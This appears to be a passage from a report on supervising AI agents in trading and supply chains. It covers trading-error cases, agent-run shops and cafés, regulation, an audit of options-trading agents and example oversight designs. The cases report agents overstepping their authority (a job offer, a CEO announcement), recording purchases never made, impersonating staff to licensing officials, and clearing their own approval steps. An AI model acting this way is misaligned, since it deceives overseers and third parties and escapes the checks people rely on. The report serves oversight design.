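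Knight's staff noticed the problem sooner than Citigroup's trader but took much longer to stop the loss. The trader recognised the order and could cancel it, although that took several attempts. Knight's staff saw a position they couldn't explain and looked for the cause first. They could have disconnected the system without knowing the cause, but that would also have interrupted customers' legitimate orders, so someone needed clear authority to do it.

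Several controls could have caught the fault. According to the SEC, a second technician might have spotted the missed server, and the emails might have revealed the fault before the opening if Knight had included them in its monitoring. Code that compared the orders entering the system with those leaving it would easily have detected the mismatch, since 212 had gone in and millions were coming out. Another part of Knight's software had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on.

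### When a correction causes the loss

Knight's staff made the fault worse by acting on incomplete information. The PRA describes a similar mistake at Citigroup in May 2018, after a hard limit had worked. To move a client's holding from another bank, Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit.

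Monitoring staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, in time for the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until after the auction. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares without selling any, and its order pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

The monitoring screen did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so staff dealt with them one after another. If the staff had done nothing, neither order would have gone through.

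### From Nike to Project Vend

The best-known supply chain case began in 2000, when Nike started using software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand and plan its shoe production. Nike ended up with too many of some slow-selling shoes and too few of some popular ones. In February 2001, it announced that the problem would cost it up to $100 million in sales that quarter. i2 replied that Nike had not followed its advice on installing the software. A bad production plan takes months to turn into unsold shoes, so Nike's planners had far more time to react than anyone at Citigroup or Knight. But there is no comparable timeline of what they saw, so it is hard to tell whether they missed the errors or couldn't correct them in time.

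A much smaller business shows more clearly what human supervisors do for an AI agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by an agent built on one of its Claude models. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run real businesses. In the first phase, the agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods below cost. The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and losing weeks became rare.

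The agent could compare suppliers online but could not pay them, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. It could set prices and make promises to customers by itself, and it made several mistakes this way in the second phase. It was ready to agree on a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. It offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. When employees voted on a name for the shop's AI manager, the agent announced that one of them had been elected chief executive, and the project's staff had to take back control.

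In the onion and security guard cases, an employee who happened to read the conversation and know the rule corrected the agent. A shop with ordinary customers might not have had such a person.

The AI manager, a second agent that had to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions, was itself an attempt at supervision. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses. Requiring the shopkeeper to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

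Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Having a person approve each purchase wouldn't prevent that kind of loss.

By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that humans probably couldn't run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than the AI did. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his remark but gives no sales figures, and Andon has an interest in the claim.

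The same article describes a mistake by another of Andon's agents, which about 25 Fortune journalists had asked to buy supplies for a conference. Handling dozens of requests at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. A supervisor who relied on the agent's notes would have thought the work was done. AllPath had similarly recorded orders that the broker never received. Checking the notes against suppliers' confirmations would have shown that the purchases had not been made.

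### A store and a café in 2026

In April 2026, Andon opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each run by an agent with human employees. The store's agent, Luna, started with $100,000. By September it had $60,000 left, and its sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to the SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes seemingly random stock and far too many candles.

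Accounts differ on who supervised the store. Petersson describes Andon's businesses as having no human decision-makers. Moneywise reports that Andon's staff still approved significant purchases, and SFGate's reporter wrote that people had to "rubber stamp" any decision the agent made. If Moneywise and SFGate are right, a person may have approved the candle purchase. An approver who checked only whether a purchase was affordable and legal would have had no reason to object.

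At the café, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, as well as 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* lists many such failures. In one, the agent placed ten orders with the same supplier within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. It also impersonated Andon employees in emails to the officials who issue alcohol licences.

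Hanna Petersson of Andon blames the strange orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. She says the agent loses track of an order once its record drops out of the window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Agents in the stock-ordering simulations made similar errors when they failed to count goods already on their way.

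The baristas were the only people on site, and they put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They could see the mistakes, but often only after delivery. Having someone approve the ten orders would have prevented little and, at the cost model's $15 per review, would have cost $150, more than the delivery fees. A few lines of code that combine orders to the same supplier would be cheaper. Review would have been more useful for the emails to the licensing office, because no spending limit applies to them and a person would probably have stopped them at a glance.

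The café's total losses are a poor measure of the cost of bad orders. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, but that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Landymore blames the spending on needless supplies. By November the bigger problem was a lack of customers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

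### Why the failures can't give a failure rate

In nearly all of these cases, someone who could have prevented the loss did not. But cases are published because something went wrong, so they are not evidence of how often human supervision works. Suppose reviewers at many companies face 1,000 serious mistakes a year. If they catch 95%, 50 get through and may become case reports. If they catch 20%, 800 get through. Either way, every published case features a person who missed the mistake. The number of cases would differ, but nobody outside the companies could calculate the catch rate from it, because they don't know the total number of mistakes.

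This also makes it hard to compare soft warnings with hard limits. On May 2, 2022, Citigroup's hard limits stopped $248 billion of orders, while its soft warnings stopped none. On another day, a trader might have read a soft warning, cancelled the order and re-entered it correctly, and no regulator would have investigated. The successes of hard limits also go unreported. If the London desk had had New York's limit, the trader would have lost a few minutes and the public would never have heard of it. The case does show that a trader can dismiss 646 warnings with one click, which is a good reason not to rely on such warnings alone against an error that large.

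The published cases are also unrepresentative. Regulators investigate losses that disturb markets, whereas a company that orders too much stock can usually avoid publicity. Most of the recent agent cases come from Andon, which deliberately publicises its agents' mistakes. Incident databases add more cases but do little to make the record more reliable. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) states in its summary that the café had caused no direct harm, but justifies the listing by saying that the café had led to violations of labour rights. According to Lichtenberg, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

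The missing control also looks obvious in hindsight. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system and added a checklist item. The SEC criticises it for preventing only an exact repeat, without asking whether its other systems might also send mistaken orders.

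## What the rules require and what products provide

The law requires trading firms in the EU and brokers in the US to have many of the controls that were missing at Citigroup and Knight Capital. These rules predate language-model agents but also apply to the orders they place. No comparable rules cover software that orders inventory or books shipping containers.

### Two rules for automated trading

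The main EU text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which the industry calls RTS 6. It binds investment firms that trade with algorithms and firms whose systems clients use to send orders to an exchange.

Before a firm starts using a trading algorithm or substantially updates one, it has to test the algorithm away from live trading, and someone chosen by senior management has to authorise it. The firm also has to set limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of exchanges it uses. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

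During trading, code has to block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume. It also has to switch the system off after a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge of the algorithm has to monitor it in real time, and so does a risk-control team that doesn't report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds. The firm needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, so it has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

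RTS 6 in effect combines hard limits with human-on-the-loop supervision. It requires a person's approval only for exceptional steps, such as changing the algorithm or sending an order that the code has blocked, and not for every order. Before the firm sends a blocked order, its risk managers must check it and a designated individual must authorise it. The exception covers only that trade.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) binds brokers and dealers with access to an exchange, including those that pass on customers' orders. A fund that isn't a broker has no duties under the rule, but its orders have to pass its broker's checks. Those checks must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker can't delegate these financial checks to the customer.

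| | RTS 6 | Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Investment firms that trade with algorithms or give clients direct access | Brokers and dealers with market access |
| Orders of abnormal price or size | Code blocks them | The broker's controls reject them |
| New or changed algorithm | A designated person authorises it | No specific duty |
| Live trading | The trader and independent risk staff monitor it | Surveillance staff get immediate reports of executed trades |
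| Kill switch | The firm must have one | No specific duty |
| Yearly review | Senior management approves a report | The chief executive certifies the controls |
| Approval of each order | No duty | No duty |

The financial checks in Rule 15c3-5 are meant to limit the broker's own exposure. If a customer's agent gradually loses the $50,000 in an account that cannot borrow, it may never come near the broker's limits. A customer who wants protection from the agent's mistakes therefore needs a separate, tighter limit.

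### Why an approval gate does not exempt an agent

MiFID II, the EU law behind RTS 6, defines algorithmic trading as having "limited or no human intervention". In a briefing for national supervisors dated February 26, 2026, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), says that a firm's agent can fall within this definition even if a trader approves every order. A person's approval makes no difference if a computer algorithm has determined the timing, price, quantity or another parameter of the order.

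ESMA's examples of such decisions include rebalancing a portfolio. A rebalancing agent that works out the $3 million sale is therefore trading algorithmically even if the fund's manager approves the plan. A program that only alerts a trader to an investment opportunity isn't trading algorithmically, as long as no algorithm executes the trade. An investment firm can't use an approval gate to avoid the tests, limits and monitoring that RTS 6 requires.

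The ESMA briefing is not binding, but law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

Part of the briefing draws on a 2024 review of firms' controls, which followed the 2022 crash caused by Citigroup's mistaken order. ESMA found that most firms had controls, but that practices differed and were not always robust. It now distinguishes hard blocks (hard limits), which firms must have, from soft blocks (soft warnings), which it strongly recommends. A limit is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, even with a third party's consent. Traders should also not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order.

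For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step to proceed, such as re-entering the order's details. That would have prevented Citigroup's trader from dismissing 646 warnings with a single click. It might not have exposed the mistake, though, because the trader could have typed 58 million into the wrong field again.

The briefing also covers large orders that software splits into small ones. Suppose the rebalancing agent splits its $3 million sale into 60 orders of $50,000, and the code blocks any order above $100,000. If a fault makes the agent keep selling, it could sell $30 million of shares in 600 orders without reaching that limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the original order as well as each small one, and to check the running total.

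A firm that buys its trading software remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after they change supplier or a machine-learning component is retrained, and warns that many small changes can add up to a large one. Language-model agents make such changes harder to manage because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a vendor can update a model it hosts, so the version a firm tested may not be the one now placing orders.

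### What supervisors said about agents in 2026

American bank regulators have so far left agents out of their main guidance on models. In April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had set the standard for how banks test and monitor their models for more than a decade. According to Ren and colleagues, the new guidance describes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and places both outside its scope. It therefore gives banks no guidance on how to validate an agent before using it. Rule 15c3-5 still applies to a broker's agent.

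Existing oversight methods would not transfer easily to AI agents. According to Ren and colleagues, these methods assume that somebody has written down the logic of a decision, that the firm's books show the state of the system, and that a tested version repeats its decisions when given the same inputs. But an agent's written reasons may not be why it acted, its memory can influence trades without appearing in the books, and it may decide differently when given the same inputs again.

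FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, discusses AI agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. The risks it lists include agents that act without human validation or approval, agents that go beyond what the user intended, and chains of steps that are hard to trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict them. The report creates no new duties and lets each firm decide where to require approval.

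The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published a toolkit for supervisors on May 25, 2026. It covers the whole life of an AI system and includes agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive, so they may influence what supervisors ask but don't require firms to supervise agents in any particular way. The report containing the toolkit also includes a survey on how firms handle governance, disclosure and record-keeping for AI, which was open until June 26, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

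The Bank of England has gone furthest in questioning whether people can approve what agents do. It held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that agentic AI "challenged" the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk managers to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do, and less on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

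These opinions come from firms that would have to pay for the approvals, and the summary gives no figures for workload or error rates. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a February meeting of outside experts, contain a similar but cautious statement that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, was more definite in June. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, she called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). Because she was referring to all actions, her remark leaves open which ones should still wait for a person.

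Breeden also raised the danger that many agents could react to the same news in the same way and all sell at once. No single firm's supervisor could see this danger. Each manager might approve a sale that looked sensible and was within the firm's limits, but the sales together could still cause a crash. Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop all trading in a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is running simulations to find which features of agents lead them to act alike. Breeden said that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

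### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

ESMA states that the EU AI Act's high-risk uses currently exclude AI-based algorithmic trading, although the list is subject to annual review. A trading system that deals directly with the public may have to meet the Act's transparency requirements, but these don't require anyone to supervise its trades.

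The list doesn't include booking freight or ordering stock either. A logistics company could still come under Article 14 through a related use. For example, an agent that assigns work to drivers or warehouse staff based on their individual behaviour is high-risk, and so is software that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. The rerouting agent is neither, because it only chooses and books ships.

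The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the duties on these listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Article 14 wouldn't apply to an ordinary rerouting or rebalancing agent on either date.

### What governs supply-chain agents

An importer's AI agent has to comply with the same contract, customs and sanctions law as the importer's staff. These laws mostly set consequences for a bad result and let the company decide how to prevent one.

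A contract made by software can bind the company using it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, courts can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the company. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets two such agents make a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. If the rerouting agent books the wrong ship, the importer can't expect to get out of the booking by showing that no planner approved it. The cost of the mistake depends largely on the carrier's cancellation terms.

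Customs law is stricter about how the work is done. Importers must use reasonable care when they declare what their goods are and what they are worth. If an AI agent changes the customs papers and the importer negligently underpays duty by $10,000, the penalty can reach $20,000, plus the unpaid duty. A customs broker, who files papers for importers under a government licence, must also exercise "responsible supervision and control" over that work. This is the closest these laws come to requiring a human supervisor, and it covers the broker's customs business, not the choice of ship.

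Under American sanctions law, a company can face civil penalties for dealing with a sanctioned shipping line even if it didn't know about the sanctions. A planner's approval doesn't protect the company if the planner also missed the problem. Code that compares every carrier and ship with the official lists would be more reliable for exact matches than a person who has just approved 50 other bookings. A person is more useful for near matches, such as a ship with a new name or an unclear owner.

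None of these laws requires the importer to have a kill switch, to test its agent before using it, or to watch it in real time. A large importer could let an agent commit it to millions of dollars of freight with fewer mandatory controls than an investment firm needs for a simple program that splits up share orders. The importer has to arrange its own protections, such as negotiating free cancellation so that it has time to undo a booking, or asking its carriers to refuse bookings above an agreed value.

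### An audit of 26 options-trading systems

The rules for brokers don't show what customers get when they connect an agent to an account. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined this for agents that trade options and found that seven of 14 brokers in an industry test ran their own interface for agents. Robinhood, which has about 27 million funded customers, opened share trading to agents in May 2026 and later added options for all its American customers.

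A share option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell 100 shares at a fixed price until a set date. The buyer can lose only what the option cost, but the seller can lose much more. If someone sells the right to buy shares they don't own, their possible loss is unlimited because the share price can keep rising. Sellers often cap the risk by buying a second option. In Wang and Saxena's example, this reduces the most a seller can lose per contract from $9,900 to $400.

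Wang and Saxena searched the software-sharing site GitHub and found 215 projects in which a language model helps to trade options. Almost all dated from 2026, 129 of them from the two weeks around a single programming contest, and three-quarters had no stars, the site's equivalent of likes. The number of projects is therefore weak evidence of how many people use them.

The researchers scored 26 systems in detail: all eight broker interfaces they found, two academic designs, the seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine less popular projects they chose for variety. They judged each system by its published code and documents, and sorted them by how much the model can do without a person. The table combines that scale with the worst loss each system's documented features allow.

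| Level | What happens before an order goes out | Systems | Systems that can reach unbounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | The model only gives advice | 4 | 0 |
| A1 | The model can only veto orders | 2 | 0 |
| A2 | A person approves every order | 3 | 3 |
| A3 | There is an approval step, but the agent can clear it, it is off by default, or a setting removes it | 7 | 4 |
| A4 | There is no approval step | 10 | 6 |

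Seventeen of the 26 systems can trade with no mandatory human step (levels A3 and A4). The nine less popular projects are not a representative sample, but excluding them raises the proportion to 13 of the remaining 17. Only three systems require a person to approve every order in every configuration.

Level A3 is the easiest to mistake for human-in-the-loop supervision. The broker tastytrade requires an agent to do a trial run before it submits an order, but the same agent can request the trial run and confirm the order. Robinhood skips its approval step if the customer asks. The scale measures the model's autonomy rather than a person's involvement. A1 limits only the model's role, so ordinary code could still place orders with nobody watching.

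All three systems that require approval for every order still allow trades with unlimited potential loss. Two of them, from the brokers Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, let an agent propose any trade that the customer's account permits. A customer who doesn't notice that an order lacks the option that would cap the loss may take it for a routine trade that brings in money. Approval limits how often the agent can act, as Wang and Saxena note, but not how much a single approved order can lose.

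### Limits that exist and limits that work

Of the 22 systems that can place orders, ten enforce order limits outside the model. Five have monitoring with a kill switch that works outside the model, and four calculate the largest possible loss before a trade and enforce a limit on it. None of the 26 systems verifies the source of the text it reads or checks its market data against an independent feed.

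A limit on trade size often doesn't control the risk of options. If a broker lets an agent sell ten contracts at a time, the customer can lose at most $4,000 with the protective options in Wang and Saxena's example, but up to $99,000 without them. Four of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss have a size limit of this kind. Restricting which trades an agent can make works better. Robinhood and the broker Alpaca don't offer or accept uncovered sales, so even an agent with no approval step can't create an unbounded loss there. It can still lose a great deal, for example by having to buy shares at the agreed price after they have fallen.

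The systems that enforce the most safeguards are among the least popular. Two projects, one with no stars and the other with three, each enforce eight of the 18 safeguards that Wang and Saxena looked for. No broker interface enforces more than three. Lumibot, an open-source platform with more than 2,000 stars, has some version of 17 but enforces none of them fully, because nearly all are instructions to the model or settings that the user has to turn on. Another product has limits on order size but never checks its option orders against them, a gap much like the one in Knight's $2 million limit.

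Only three of the eight broker interfaces document a limit outside the model. The other five don't necessarily break Rule 15c3-5, since a broker may check orders after they leave the agent's interface, and one of the eight, OKX, is a cryptocurrency exchange. The audit credits only published safeguards, and it gives them full credit even when a user may have switched them off. One person scored the first group of systems, and language models helped to score the rest. The audit didn't measure how well two independent scorers would agree. It also doesn't cover professional trading firms, which rarely publish their software.

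Wang and Saxena found no public report of a real loss caused by an autonomous options agent. Their counts cover what these products allow and don't measure how often things go wrong. Still, a customer can't assume that a broker has worked out how an agent should be supervised. Robinhood's documents are inconsistent about which options trades an agent can make, so a careful customer who read only one could misjudge how much authority the agent has.

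### How much autonomy firms report

The best survey of financial firms predates most agents. In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA asked British financial firms about their uses of AI, and nearly 120 replied. They said 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, defined as AI that makes a range of decisions alone but involves a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

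These percentages count uses, regardless of how many decisions each one makes or how much money it handles. A program that sorts customers' emails counts as much as one that trades, so the 2% could include very important systems or none. The firms also classified their own systems, and the audit of options agents shows how much such labels can hide. A firm might call a system semi-autonomous because it has an approval step, even if a setting can remove it. A new edition of the survey was due in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

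No supervisory authority asks supply-chain managers the same questions. Consultants and software sellers survey them, but usually about adoption and benefits. For example, project44 presented its customers with a figure of 13% of respondents reporting measurable value. A more useful survey would ask which actions an agent can complete before anyone sees them, up to what value, and how long the company then has to cancel. Two importers could both truthfully answer that they use autonomous agents, even if one lets an agent book $2,000 of freight with free cancellation and the other lets it book $200,000 without it.

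## Designing supervision: two worked cases

The law lets an importer decide where its agent needs human supervision, and even a trading firm has to decide for itself which plans need prior approval. The procedure below combines published proposals with evidence on what reviewers catch. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure in a supply chain or an investment firm. The amounts, rates and times in the two designs are illustrative.

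### The procedure

1. List everything the agent can do that has an effect outside its own workspace, including sending messages and cancelling things.
2. Grade each action by the loss a mistake would cause, how long the company can still reverse it, how fast the harm grows, and whether a person knows something relevant that the agent doesn't.
3. Assign each action to approval, to watching with the power to stop it, or to review afterwards.
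4. Set hard limits that apply whichever of these the company chooses.
5. Write down when the agent must escalate a case, to whom, and what happens if nobody answers.
6. Count the reviews this creates and staff them, or send fewer cases to people.
7. Measure what reviewers catch, what they wrongly block, and what gets past everyone.

Published schemes grade actions largely by reversibility. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026, working draft) rank twelve classes of action in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, from reading data to creating other agents. They call a trade that the firm can still cancel partially reversible and a payment irreversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) grades actions by both reversibility and impact. In its sequence of checks, code first refuses forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and a person reviews only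 the rest.

Neither scheme covers what the reviewer knows, although a review adds little unless the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. Approval makes most sense when the harm is large, hard to reverse and something the reviewer could recognise. If the harm builds slowly, someone can watch and step in. Small or reversible mistakes need only a later review, mainly to find those that the agent keeps repeating. The company can rely only on hard limits to prevent large, sudden harm that no reviewer would recognise beforehand.

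The company should settle the grades in advance, because reviewers may disagree about them. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 of 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent whose developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The agent asks the user about actions that are always irreversible, and a language model decides whether to ask about those that are sometimes irreversible. Six of the 12 people who tried it saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though participants did want to approve payments.

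### The rerouting agent

Under the cost model, approving a rebooking costs $213 and prevents 1.2% of the loss a mistake would cause. Approval therefore pays when a mistake would cost more than about $17,750, which the importer rounds to $18,000.

This figure is the cost of running out of stock, not the price of the freight. Ordinary code can estimate it from a table that the importer's staff maintain. If a factory has four days of parts left and the new ship would arrive in eight days, the factory would go four days without parts. At $10,000 a day, the possible loss is $40,000. For garden chairs with six weeks of stock, the loss is close to zero.

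| Action | Supervision |
|---|---|
| Read schedules and compare sailings | Runs alone |
| Ask a carrier about arrival times | Runs alone, from a fixed set of questions |
| Book a sailing, possible loss under $18,000 | Runs alone, and a planner reviews a random sample |
| Book a sailing, possible loss of $18,000 or more, cancellable for 24 hours for up to $500 | Agent books provisionally, and the booking lapses unless a planner approves it |
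| Book a sailing, possible loss of $18,000 or more, not cancellable on those terms | Waits for a planner |
| Give up the old slot | Only after the carrier has confirmed the new booking and a planner has given any approval it needs |
| Change truck appointments | Runs alone once the new booking is final |
| Change customs papers | Agent drafts them, and the customs broker checks and files them |

The provisional booking is the most useful of these arrangements. The agent secures the space within minutes, but the importer isn't committed until a planner approves the booking. If nobody has approved it an hour before the cancellation deadline, code cancels it.

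Locus' *AI Dispatch Autonomy Levels*, guidance from a seller of logistics software, suggests tighter control for high-value capacity changes, new arrival times sent to customers, routes that raise regulatory questions, and responses to disruption. The first three fit the grading above. The last is doubtful as a general rule, since Alibaba's human buyers handled the lockdowns worse than its algorithm did. During a disruption, planners should contribute what they learn from customers and carriers, but they shouldn't start booking everything by hand.

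Hard limits allow the agent to book only with contracted carriers that have passed a sanctions check, and to spend no more than $8,000 per container and $200,000 a day. It can hold only one replacement booking per container. Code also compares the carrier's confirmation with the order and stops the process if the ship, date or number of containers differs. Spending caps reduced the worst results in Long and colleagues' simulations, but this cap would need a planned exception for days when a port closes.

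Suppose the agent learns at 3 a.m. that 40 containers of factory parts will miss their connection, and the best alternative stops taking bookings at 6 a.m. If the importer can cancel a booking on the alternative under the terms above, the agent books it provisionally and a planner decides at 8 a.m. Otherwise, the agent phones the planner on call, then a second one after 20 minutes. If neither answers, it leaves the old booking in place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that an agent pause when it gets no answer, and that the screen clearly show that it has paused.

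Pausing can also lose money. If six such calls went unanswered in a year and half of them cost the importer $40,000 each, it would lose $120,000. Paying a planner $100 a night to be on call would cost $36,500 a year. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge a handover and how long they take to gain competent control. The second measure matters more at night, because a planner who answers at once may still need 20 minutes to understand the case.

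Each decision also needs one person responsible for it. The planner on duty is responsible for approvals, and the supply chain manager for the thresholds and the list of carriers. The customs broker is responsible for what the broker files, though the importer stays liable for its declarations. If a new route adds a country, the broker should see it before the planner approves the booking, because the planner may not know whether the added country changes the customs duty or requires a licence. When a carrier disputes a cancellation, the planner takes over the correspondence so that the agent can't agree to a fee.

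Suppose the agent handles 40 rebookings on a normal day, of which 30 go through automatically, eight need approval and two hit a hard limit. At 15 minutes each, a planner needs two and a half hours to review the last ten and 45 minutes to check a sample of three automatic bookings. One planner can do this and still have time to phone customers. If a port closes and 60 bookings need approval, reviewing them would take 15 hours. The importer should then call in a second planner, sort the queue by possible loss and booking deadline, and group containers for the same customer into one plan.

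*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers measures for the final step, including the share of escalations in which the review changed the outcome or confirmed a required approval, the seconds of human time per authorised action, and the share of unauthorised actions that the agent carried out without asking. Another is how often the company reverses a reversible action in time. An importer could test this by cancelling a few provisional bookings.

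### The rebalancing agent

The fund's manager knows about client withdrawals and the investment policy, but probably can't predict next week's prices. The manager should therefore approve the plan and leave the timing of individual orders to the agent.

By the cost model's figures for trades, a review prevents an average loss of 0.024% of a plan's value. If a review takes half an hour and costs $30, and wrongly blocked plans add an average cost of $25 per review, requiring approval saves money on plans worth more than about $230,000.

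| Shares as a part of the fund | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 55% to 65% | Invest deposits and dividends alone, up to $230,000 a day |
| 50% to 55%, or 65% to 70% | Prepare a plan to return to 60%, which the manager approves as a whole |
| Below 50% or above 70% | Nothing until a second price source confirms the figures, then a plan that both the manager and a risk officer approve |

With shares at 66%, the manager approves the securities, the amounts and the worst acceptable prices in the $3 million plan. The agent can then send its 60 orders without asking again. The widest band guards against bad data, because an apparent overnight jump from 60% to 72% is more likely to come from a wrong price than from a real gain.

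Code limits each order to $100,000 and the running total to the approved plan. It rejects any security that isn't on the list, any price more than 0.5% worse than the market's, and any borrowing. It makes the agent buy $50,000 of bonds after each $50,000 of shares it sells, so if someone stops the agent halfway, the fund has at most $50,000 in unplanned cash. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that a stop button is only useful if the system also handles actions already in progress. Here, the kill switch cancels all open orders, and the manager makes any missing purchase by hand.

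An experiment in *Authority-Inference Separation*, by Ren and colleagues, shows why these limits belong in code. The agent could only propose a trade, and code outside the model checked the fund's rules and the approvals before issuing a one-time permission for that exact trade. An agent without this arrangement accepted all 36 unauthorised actions in the test, and an agent with the rules in its instructions accepted 20. The separated design accepted none and still let all eight valid trades through. The test was small and involved no real market.

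The circuit breaker should respond to losses that the agent itself could have caused, measured by comparing the agent's average price with the market's average price over the same hours. If the agent does 0.5% worse on the $3 million sale, it has lost $15,000, and the breaker cancels the open orders and requires approval for every later trade, including the small ones. The fund's total value is a poor measure because a 2% fall in share prices would cost this fund $660,000 however well the agent traded. The breaker would then require approval for trades after a market fall, when managers may be most reluctant to rebalance. Ren and colleagues found that studies of trading agents almost never measure the cost of carrying out orders, so the fund would have to base the breaker's threshold on its own records.

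Because some faults cause no immediate loss, the breaker should also trip when the agent's record of its holdings differs from the broker's, or when an order has no order number, as happened in AllPath.

Anyone on the desk may stop the agent, but only the risk officer may reset it. The manager shouldn't have that power, because the manager is waiting for the trades. Before resetting the agent, the risk officer finds out what caused the loss and checks every position against the broker's records. After the reset, the next ten plans need approval, whatever their size. If the breaker trips twice in three months, the decision to reset the agent passes to the investment committee.

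### The objection about speed

A company that bought an agent to act within minutes still gets that speed in the rerouting design, where 30 of the 40 daily bookings go through without a person and the provisional ones secure their space just as quickly. If people had to approve everything, the agent would go back to being a program that makes recommendations. Much of an agent's speed also comes from the work before the decision, as it does for project44's agent, which leaves the booking to an analyst.

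Waiting for human review matters even less for the rebalancing agent. When LiveTradeBench delayed share trades by two days, returns barely changed. If a fund rebalances six times a year, its manager can spend half an hour reviewing each plan.

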